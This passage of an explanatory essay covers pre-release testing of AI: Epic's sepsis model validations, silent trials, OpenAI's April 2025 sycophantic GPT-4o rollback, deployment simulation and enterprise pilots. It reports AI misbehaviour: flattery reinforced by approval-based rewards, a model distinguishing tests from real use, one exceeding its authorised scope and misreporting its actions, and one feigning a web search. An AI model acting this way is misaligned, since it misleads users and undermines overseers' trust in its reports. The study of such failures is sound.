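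Epic's definition makes the model look more useful than it is. If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon and the score rises at one o'clock, the alert counts as correct but comes too late to help. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They suspected that some of the model's inputs encoded what clinicians already suspected, and the University of Michigan quotes the conclusion that such models did not seem to get more out of patient data than clinicians did.

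Results elsewhere were no better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model's first version, with 11 sets of results and more than 922,000 patients, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Nine of the 11 came from a single hospital network. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in the network's hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Its warnings were therefore least reliable in the hospitals that most needed them, and a test at three sites could easily miss this instability.

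None of this proves that the model injured anyone. Doctors could still recognise sepsis themselves, so a patient who gets no alert is roughly as well off as they would have been without the model, unless staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance. The drawbacks of false alerts are more obvious, and Patel and colleagues mention unnecessary tests, unnecessary antibiotics and avoidable transfers to intensive care.

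### The second version

*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reported that Epic had changed the model to improve its accuracy. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it. Hospitals can adjust it using records of their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

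In February 2026, Wong and colleagues published the first multicentre external validation of Epic's new sepsis model. Epic's own tests at three sites had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, for which the paper cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company. The researchers analysed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, starting when each system installed the model. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

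| Health system | Encounters | AUROC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new model performed better than the first version at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors seemed to recognise sepsis.

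The differences between sites are still large. A threshold of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to one of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients with sepsis or send its staff far too many alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, mainly because sepsis was much less common there.

The last column of the table shows how many patients met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before the hospital had a blood count result. Epic advises against relying on scores from that period, so the researchers excluded these patients. If we include them and count them as missed, Michigan's 60% falls to about 42%. Doctors may well have spotted many of them without help, since they were already ill enough on arrival to meet the criteria.

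Staff would also see far more false alarms than the table suggests if they responded to every high score. To find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, they would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Most studies check whether a patient's highest score before sepsis begins crossed the threshold, but a nurse sees a new score every 15 minutes and doesn't know which one will be the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) measured the second version both ways in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%.

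Because the model was tested after installation, its alerts could also affect the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the researchers used those same orders to decide who had a suspected infection, so an alert could make its own prediction more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after installation, which suggests that this effect was small. Their definition also left out patients whom nobody treated for sepsis, so the results don't include the worst misses.

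### Why a better model does not vindicate the order

Epic can fairly say that its second model is much better and that its own figures were about right this time. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported the company's response to the review by Patel and colleagues. Epic said that most of the reviewed studies covered first-generation models and that an independent study had now validated the current sepsis model at four health systems. It also said that it already advised customers to validate and customise its models locally.

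However, both versions reached hundreds of hospitals after Epic's own tests at three sites. Those tests greatly overstated the accuracy of the first version and slightly understated the average accuracy of the second. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures in 2019 or 2023 couldn't have known whether they were too high or too low. Whether it was right to adopt the model depends on the evidence it had then, so a good result in 2026 doesn't justify the decision.

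Hospitals' early reliance on the model also limited later tests. Wong and colleagues write that the ideal study would have run both versions without showing staff the scores, but that this wasn't feasible because the hospitals depended on the models for clinical care. The hospitals did keep the old version running in the background after the new one went live, which suggests that a hospital could have done the reverse, hiding the new scores for a few months while staff continued to use the old alerts.

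An earlier test might not have stopped organisations from using the first version. More than 100 still used it four years after the Michigan study, despite the study's bad result. Some may have run their own tests and found that it worked well enough with their patients, and others may never have checked.

### The checks hospitals make

Epic's advice to validate locally is sensible, given how much the results vary. But it leaves much of the testing to hospitals, and many don't do it. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed American Hospital Association surveys in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Among hospitals with predictive models in 2024, 70.7% said they had evaluated most or all of them for accuracy, up from 62.6% a year earlier, and 56.9% said they had evaluated them for bias, up from 45%. After installation, 58.1% had monitored them.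 About 70% to 80% of the hospitals got models from their records software supplier. In 2024, 16.8% were unsure where their models came from, up from 1% in 2023.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used a different sample from the 2024 survey and found lower rates of 65.6% for accuracy, 52.9% for bias and 53.3% for monitoring. About a third of hospitals did none of the three for most of their models, and a little under half did all three. These figures probably overstate how much hospitals test, since a hospital's own representative answered the questions and a hospital that had checked six models out of ten would still count. The survey also doesn't show whether hospitals tested models before or after installing them, because a hospital could say yes even if it had checked a model years after installation.

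In both analyses, hospitals most often skipped the checks for bias, which would reveal harm to subgroups, and for problems after installation, which would reveal a model that gets worse over time. Wong and colleagues compared the second sepsis model's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which it did much worse than the group's rate of sepsis would predict. A hospital can't assume the same of the other models it uses.

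Everson and colleagues also examined whether testing predictive models was related to how soon hospitals adopted generative AI, the kind that writes notes and messages. Of the hospitals that did only one of the three checks, 61% were already using generative AI. Of those that did all three, 40% were using it and another 40% planned to within the next year. Hospitals that do more checks may take longer to adopt it, but the difference may also reflect ownership, since for-profit hospitals were much more likely to be planning to use it than to be using it already.

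The same figures imply that about 23% of hospitals using both kinds of AI did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models. Hospital use of generative AI has since grown quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 61% of hospitals had generative AI built into their records software in 2025, up from 31.5% in the 2024 survey.

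### What silent deployment can test

A hospital can do much of this testing before anyone relies on the model. Silent deployment, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, hides the model's scores from the staff treating the patients. Researchers record each score and its time, then compare the score with what later happened to the patient.

A silent trial can reveal faults that tests on old records miss, before doctors see the model's predictions. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting whether infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The researchers found that the new patients differed from the earlier ones in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further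 sets of silent data.

Silent deployment also tests the connections between the model and the hospital's software. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside medical records, adds that silent deployment can expose mistakes in how researchers chose their original patients. For example, they might have excluded everyone who went home within a day. At admission, no one can tell which patients those will be, so the model has to score them too, and its accuracy may fall.

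Hiding a sepsis model's scores also keeps its alerts from influencing the diagnosis. The method works for other tools too. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers in England's health service first ran an AI system without showing its findings to radiologists, then used the results to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents. But silent trials are not yet a standard test. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that they vary widely and lack formal guidance.

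A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alerts, because they don't receive any. In the Michigan study, the model produced about seven false alerts for every true one. A nurse who received these alerts might examine every patient and catch sepsis earlier, or might learn to dismiss the alerts, including the true ones. A doctor might also give antibiotics to patients who didn't need them, or worry less about a patient with a low score. The model's accuracy in a silent trial would be the same in all these cases, although its value and safety would be very different.

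The workflow around a model can also fail. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an AI system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes, which had matched specialists on past images. In clinics in Thailand, poor lighting and slow internet made it reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. A silent trial using the clinics' own cameras and connections would probably have revealed the rejected images, but not how much time nurses would spend dealing with them.

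### Trial phases for hospital AI

Several researchers have adapted the phases of drug trials to hospital AI. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) proposed one framework because the effects of a medical AI system depend heavily on who uses it and where. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) set out a more recent version with four phases.

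The first phase tests the model, including how it handles missing data, before it is connected to patient care. For a sepsis model, this phase should also compare results across patient groups. The second is silent deployment, in which the model runs but clinicians do not see its output. In the third, clinicians see the output but keep control of decisions, while researchers measure patient outcomes, staff workload and how often clinicians override the system. The fourth is monitoring, with rules written in advance for when to recalibrate, suspend or retire the model.

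Xu and colleagues want acceptance criteria, named people in charge and a way to reverse the change before a tool moves to the next phase. They also state that success in silent deployment is not enough to justify live use. If hospitals followed this plan, a tool could not advance until it met the requirements of its current phase. The plan is only a proposal, illustrated with nine osteoporosis tools, and they don't claim that all nine exist as validated products.

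The third phase needs a comparison group, as a drug trial does. One option is a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards switch on the alerts at different times, usually in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. *DEPLOYR* suggests an easier method for tools that show an alert only above a threshold. Patients just below the threshold are very similar to those just above it, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. This method measures the alert's effect only near the threshold, so it provides little evidence about the sickest patients. Wong and colleagues also cite a randomised trial from 2022 that used a sepsis warning system in an emergency department to try to get antibiotics to patients sooner.

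Monitoring a model becomes harder once staff act on its alerts. If a doctor treats a patient early enough to prevent sepsis, the alert may look like a false alarm in the records. A successful model could then seem to be getting worse, and if the hospital retrained it on those records, it might stop flagging the kind of patients it had helped.

The main objection to phases is that they take time and skilled staff, though a large health system needn't take long. Emory's part of the 2026 study covered two months and included 1,880 patients with sepsis, and Michigan's covered four months and included 1,345. A silent trial of similar length would have been short compared with the roughly four years between the second version's release and its first multicentre validation.

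A small hospital might see only 100 sepsis cases a year. If the model caught 60 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the hospital would learn almost nothing about subgroups. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study argued that health systems should employ data scientists who can evaluate such models, but Fierce Healthcare reports that it also warned that more complex models might make local validation impossible. Developers would then have to publish their models' performance and the settings in which they measured it, or give outsiders the code and data to check. It would help small hospitals most if the developer ran a silent trial across many of them before release and reported results separately for each type of hospital.

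## The April 2025 ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model's responses were too flattering and agreeable. Unlike Boeing, OpenAI didn't need a regulator's approval to launch, and it could reverse the launch in about a day. It also ran its safety tests before trying the update on users, so safety nominally came first.

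OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives the fullest account of the tests. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth or the user's own good. For example, a sycophantic model might praise a user's plan to spend their savings on a weak business idea. OpenAI wrote that the updated model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this could affect people's mental health.

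### The checks before release

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It put each candidate through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert trials, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
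| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product, leaves others with the old one, and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the version. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and how people used the model. These are surrogate measures of value, since someone can like an answer that doesn't help them.

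An A/B test detects small average gains much more easily than rare harms. Suppose 10,000 people try each version of a model, and 60% of the old version's users come back the next day, compared with 62% of the new version's. If the versions were equally attractive, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100 tests, so the new version looks clearly better. Now suppose it also makes one user in 5,000 unhealthily dependent on it. The test group would include about two such people, and they would count as successes because they come back every day.

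The safety evaluations were the only checks that OpenAI described as blocking, and they were poorly suited to finding sycophancy. A test for malicious users might check whether the model helps someone build a weapon, but a sycophantic model can harm a well-meaning user who asks for nothing forbidden. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but it had used them more to track progress than to stop launches. It had no launch test for sycophancy, so running the safety evaluations even earlier would have made no difference.

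### User approval as a training reward

User approval also influenced the update before the A/B test began. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

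As a made-up example, suppose an honest answer to the business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer earns 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one earns 0.5 + 0.4*w*. Training therefore favours the flattering answer once *w* exceeds 0.375.

The same arithmetic can explain why testing each change separately might miss the problem. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, and OpenAI said that each had looked beneficial on its own. If two changes each move 0.2 of the weight from the primary signal towards approval, either one alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.72 to 0.58, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.66 to 0.64, a reversal that only a test of the combined model could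 find.

Training on approval also made the A/B result less informative. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that users would rate highly, then used ratings as part of the evidence that the update was good. The result still had some value, because training can fail and the test included other measures, but it was weaker evidence of benefit than the same result from a model OpenAI hadn't trained on ratings. El and Zou's experiment with simulated audiences carried a similar risk, since the models sometimes became more deceptive as they learned to win approval.

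### The decision to launch

OpenAI then had good test results, but some experts sensed that something was wrong. Their review was advisory, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

Later reporting suggests that the warning may have been clearer than OpenAI's account implies. OpenAI had written that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. In November 2025, the New York Times published an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily, according to the reprint in Khaleej Times. The team in charge of the chatbot's tone found HH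 too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, according to a summary by The Decoder.

These accounts are hard to reconcile fully. OpenAI had a reason to describe the warning as vague, and employees speaking months later already knew how the launch had turned out. Staff who complained about tone could also have meant flattery. But in both accounts, staff raised a concern and the company launched the update anyway.

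The two accounts also differ on the order of the tests. OpenAI lists the expert trials before the A/B test, though it says only that the safety checks had to come first. In the newspaper's version, HH had already won the A/B test when the experts tried it. If that is right, the experts had to argue against a measured gain, which is harder than raising a doubt about one candidate among several.

Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. This is fair, but a company can't cancel every update that makes a few testers uneasy, because some of them will be wrong. OpenAI could have responded to the unease with another test, such as having someone read 200 answers. If one answer in 20 was noticeably flattering, that person would have found about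 ten.

Such a test was probably feasible. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, although their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. By August the company had a working score for sycophancy. A bad result might well have stopped the update, since OpenAI withdrew it soon after recognising the problem.

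### What two days of use revealed

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model "too sycophantic and annoying".

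This speed supports the argument for gradual public release, which is that some harms appear only in real use. OpenAI made this argument in its account of the failure, writing that evaluations can't predict every problem and that real use helps it notice subtle ones, such as a change in tone. Developers also can't write good tests for uses they don't know about, and OpenAI had learned that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

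The argument also applies over the longer term. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden leap from toy problems to world-changing systems. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a continuous development. If that is right, developers can learn from problems with today's models how to make the next ones safer, while mistakes still do relatively little harm.

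The April release only partly supports this. The A/B test also involved real use, and its result was wrong. Wider exposure helped, but the form of the feedback was probably at least as important, because a complaint can explain what is wrong with an answer, while a thumbs-up only records that someone liked it. OpenAI might have learned the same thing by asking a few thousand volunteers for written comments, without exposing every user to the model. The release also wasn't very gradual, since it went from a small test group to full rollout in about a day.

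The fault was also unusually easy to notice because it was common, it appeared in single answers, and users could compare the new model with the one they had used the week before. Two days would reveal much less about a harm that builds up slowly, such as a lonely person replacing friends with a chatbot. Restoring the old model also doesn't undo everything, for example if a user quit a job that weekend because the new model encouraged it.

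Signs of slower harm appeared before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other company leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored after the rollback, also had problems with sycophancy. Users reacted to a sudden increase in flattery, but they might not have complained about a lower level they were used to. The emails don't show how many people were harmed or whether the model caused their beliefs.

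A company could look for slow harms by following the same users for several months, but frequent updates make this difficult. A new version of GPT-4o arrived every two or three months on average. A user who became dependent over three months would often have talked to two versions, and researchers would struggle to tell which one was responsible. The company could keep a small comparison group on the old version for longer, though they would miss any improvements.

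### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised better evaluations, including tests for sycophancy, and said some launches would have an extra early test for users who opted in.

Within about three months, OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The main GPT-5 chat model then scored 0.052 on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI was now using A/B tests to check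 for a harm as well as user approval, which corrected one of the main weaknesses of the April test.

However, a good score is less convincing after the model has been trained against it, as was the case with thumbs-up ratings. The model might learn to flatter in ways the grader doesn't recognise. The A/B figures are better evidence than results from the fixed messages because they come from real conversations, but they could have the same weakness if a similar grader produced them.

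Tests for harms that develop slowly took longer to add. In August, OpenAI still described emotional dependency as hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. In October, about six months after the April update and seven after the first emails, it added launch tests for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the answers that fell short of its standards by 65–80%.

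The record on early testing is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model in April 2026. That resembles the promised early test, but partners may use a model very differently from ordinary people who volunteer to try it.

The best evidence that behaviour can now block a launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting what it had done. People had expected the model to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, from the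 following month, so cancelling it probably had a real commercial cost.

This single decision concerned deception and overreach during tasks, so it doesn't show whether mild flattery in a popular model would also stop a launch. OpenAI also still controls the gate and could make it advisory again. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

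### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has also developed a way to learn from real use without exposing anyone to the new model. It described the method, deployment simulation, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026). Researchers randomly sample recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write a new reply.

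Another AI model then checks the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, while an automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast rate for that fault. After the release, researchers repeat the measurement on real conversations to check the forecast. The method resembles silent deployment in a hospital, but uses past conversations instead of live data.

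Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested and so behave better than usual. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

The full study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), covers about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. Among other things, the researchers tested whether the simulation could predict if a fault would become more or less common with the next version. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The table shows the results for prohibited content, such as harassment or extremism.

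| Actual change in the fault's frequency | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All cases | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The 92% accuracy applies only to faults whose frequency turned out to change a lot, and nobody knows before a launch which faults those will be. For smaller changes, the simulation did little better than chance. With only 13 cases, its true accuracy on large changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to almost 100%. The researchers also made nine of the 13 predictions after the launches they concerned. They revised the other four, which concerned GPT-5.4, after the launch but before looking at the outcomes.

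Williams and colleagues' main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred better than assuming the rate would stay the same as the old model's. The results for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 didn't support this. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20, but not on average. It was more useful when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it did better in eight of 11 cases.

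Some individual errors were large. The simulation predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, which engineers may be able to fix. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

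The method also misses rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Deliberate attacks on the model are a better way to look for these. Old conversations may also be a poor guide when a new model's abilities change how people use it.

OpenAI has nevertheless continued to use the method, which its *How we measure alignment* (2026) still included in December. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company has also extended the method to its own staff's coding tasks, and staff must now wait for a blocking alignment evaluation before using a new model.

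Deployment simulation would probably have caught the sycophancy in the April 2025 update if the grader had been set to check for it, because the fault was common and visible in single replies. But sycophancy wasn't one of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the 2026 study. The closest were reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional reliance. The forecast predicted that the rate of encouraging emotional reliance would fall slightly, from 12.6 cases per 100,000 replies with the previous model to 10.6 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 32.1.

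One possible reason is that the simulation replaces only a single reply, while a user's reliance on a model develops over many. This may not be the main reason, since Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also ran longer conversations with simulated users designed to draw out bad answers about mental health and emotional reliance. Such tests can show whether the model's answers get worse as a conversation goes on. Researchers would still have to follow real users to find out whether people sleep less or see fewer friends after three months of such conversations.

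## Company pilots that measure savings before stability

Most companies that use AI buy it from a developer such as OpenAI and have little control over the model, but they can test whether it suits their work. They typically watch a demonstration, run a pilot, write a business case and then give more people access.

### From demonstration to wider access

The table shows a typical sequence, though many companies depart from it.

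| Step | Who uses the system | Tasks | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The seller's staff, while managers watch | A few examples that the seller has prepared | Everyone in the room sees every answer |
| Pilot | A few dozen volunteers, often keen users of AI | Common, well-defined work | Staff read each result before using it |
| Business case | Nobody new, since finance staff extrapolate from the pilot | The pilot's tasks, multiplied across the workforce | The forecast often assumes that checking will get quicker |
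| Wider access | Most staff, and sometimes customers | Whatever people ask for | Spot checks, or none if the system acts by itself |

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, interviewed people at 52 organisations for NANDA, an MIT project on infrastructure for AI agents. One head of IT had seen dozens of demonstrations that year and thought one or two of the products were useful. Many of the strongest deployments began with employees who already used ChatGPT or Claude by choice. These employees are good at finding out what a tool can do, but their results don't show how well reluctant colleagues will use it.

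Executives also preferred to spend on sales and marketing, partly because results such as email response times are easy to measure. A legal department that reduces compliance violations has less to show the board. The preference for easily measured results also affects what a pilot measures, because the company can time a task on the first day but may wait months for a complaint.

Saving time can be a real benefit. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes advisers who used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now type a prompt. However, that time saving doesn't measure how often the system gives a customer the wrong discount.

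### What a supervised pilot leaves out

Careful checking during a pilot protects customers, but it also hides faults in the system. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers try out an AI assistant that makes a mistake in one draft letter in ten. The handlers know the assistant is on trial and catch 95% of these, so one letter in 200 reaches a policyholder with a mistake in it. If busy handlers catch only 60% after the rollout, the figure rises to one in 25, although the assistant hasn't changed. The saving per letter would probably rise too, because hurried checking takes less time.

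The pilot also includes hardly any hostile users. Employees have little reason to trick the assistant into approving a false claim, but some customers may try. If the insurer opens the assistant to 500,000 policyholders and one in 10,000 makes an attempt, there will be 50 attempts, and anyone who finds a trick that works can share it.

Unusual requests are rare in pilots because companies choose common tasks, where the savings are largest. Even a common request can cause trouble if somebody phrases it differently. Rabanser and colleagues gave AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) five rewordings of each instruction and found that many models remained sensitive to the wording. The same models handled technical faults well, such as tools that failed to respond. Volunteers in a pilot may learn which wording works and stick to it, so their success rate could be higher than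 a new user's.

If an assistant drafts a letter with the wrong payment amount, a handler can correct it, but if the assistant has permission to make payments itself, the wrong amount has already been paid. In a simulated customer-service test, Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends checking whether repeated trials all succeed, leave the stored records correct and cause no side effects. A pilot in which the assistant only writes drafts can't test this.

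Heavy use can slow a system down, and it may also change the answers. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the models' deliberate randomness where the developer allowed it, but results still varied between runs. One explanation they give is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the system. The insurer's plan to go from 50 users to 2,000 would multiply its own load by 40.

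### Success on every try

Suppose a claim goes through eight steps and a mistake at any of them spoils the result. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole claim right only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. To get 90% of claims right, it would have to get each step right 98.7% of the time.

A score of 90% can also describe two different systems. One might fail a tenth of the time on every kind of task, while another might always succeed on nine kinds and always fail on the tenth. If each system repeats a randomly chosen task eight times, the first gets all eight right 43% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The second is much easier to manage, because the company can give the tenth kind of task to a person. A company can't distinguish the two systems with a pilot that tries each task once.

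*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score for agents that measures the chance that all *k* tries at a task succeed. If *c* of *n* test runs succeed, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. For example, if an agent succeeds in five of six runs, there are five ways to choose four successful runs and 15 ways to choose any four. Its estimated chance of succeeding in all four tries is therefore 5/15, or 33%, even though its single-try success rate is 83%.

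The best current models still score lower when measured this way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average fell to 86% when the score required four correct answers to each of the four variants, or 16 in all.

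A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent failures, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual scores were much higher because the failures clustered on particular questions. Across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time. A company could find questions of the first kind with a single try if its pilot included them.

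Cutting costs after the pilot could also make a system less consistent. Developers let customers make each answer cheaper by limiting how much reasoning a model does first. When Kelly and colleagues switched GPT-6.2 Astra from very high to low reasoning effort, its accuracy on single tries fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its score for getting all 16 tries right fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. Gemini 4 Neon's scores hardly changed. A company that pilots one setting and buys another therefore needs to repeat the test.

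These figures don't predict how often a customer-service assistant will fail. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The test used single questions, with no tools or conversation. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly without a calculator, but nobody tested them on repeats or variants, so an inconsistent model could still be better than the staff it assists.

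### Klarna's customer-service assistant

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced the first month's results of an assistant that used OpenAI's technology and was already live in 23 markets. According to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement from the assistant.

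Klarna measured more than savings. It said that customers were about as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% because the assistant resolved problems more accurately. The drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence of quality, since customers often come back when an answer was wrong. But some may come back because they were unhappy with a correct answer, and others may give up after a bad one.

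The claim about 700 agents depends on how Klarna counted. Dividing 2.3 million conversations among 700 people gives each about 150 per working day, which would take more than 27 hours at 11 minutes each. The claim could still be right, because human agents often handle several chats at once and the 11 minutes may include waiting. But it is an estimate of labour and doesn't show that the assistant could do everything those agents did.

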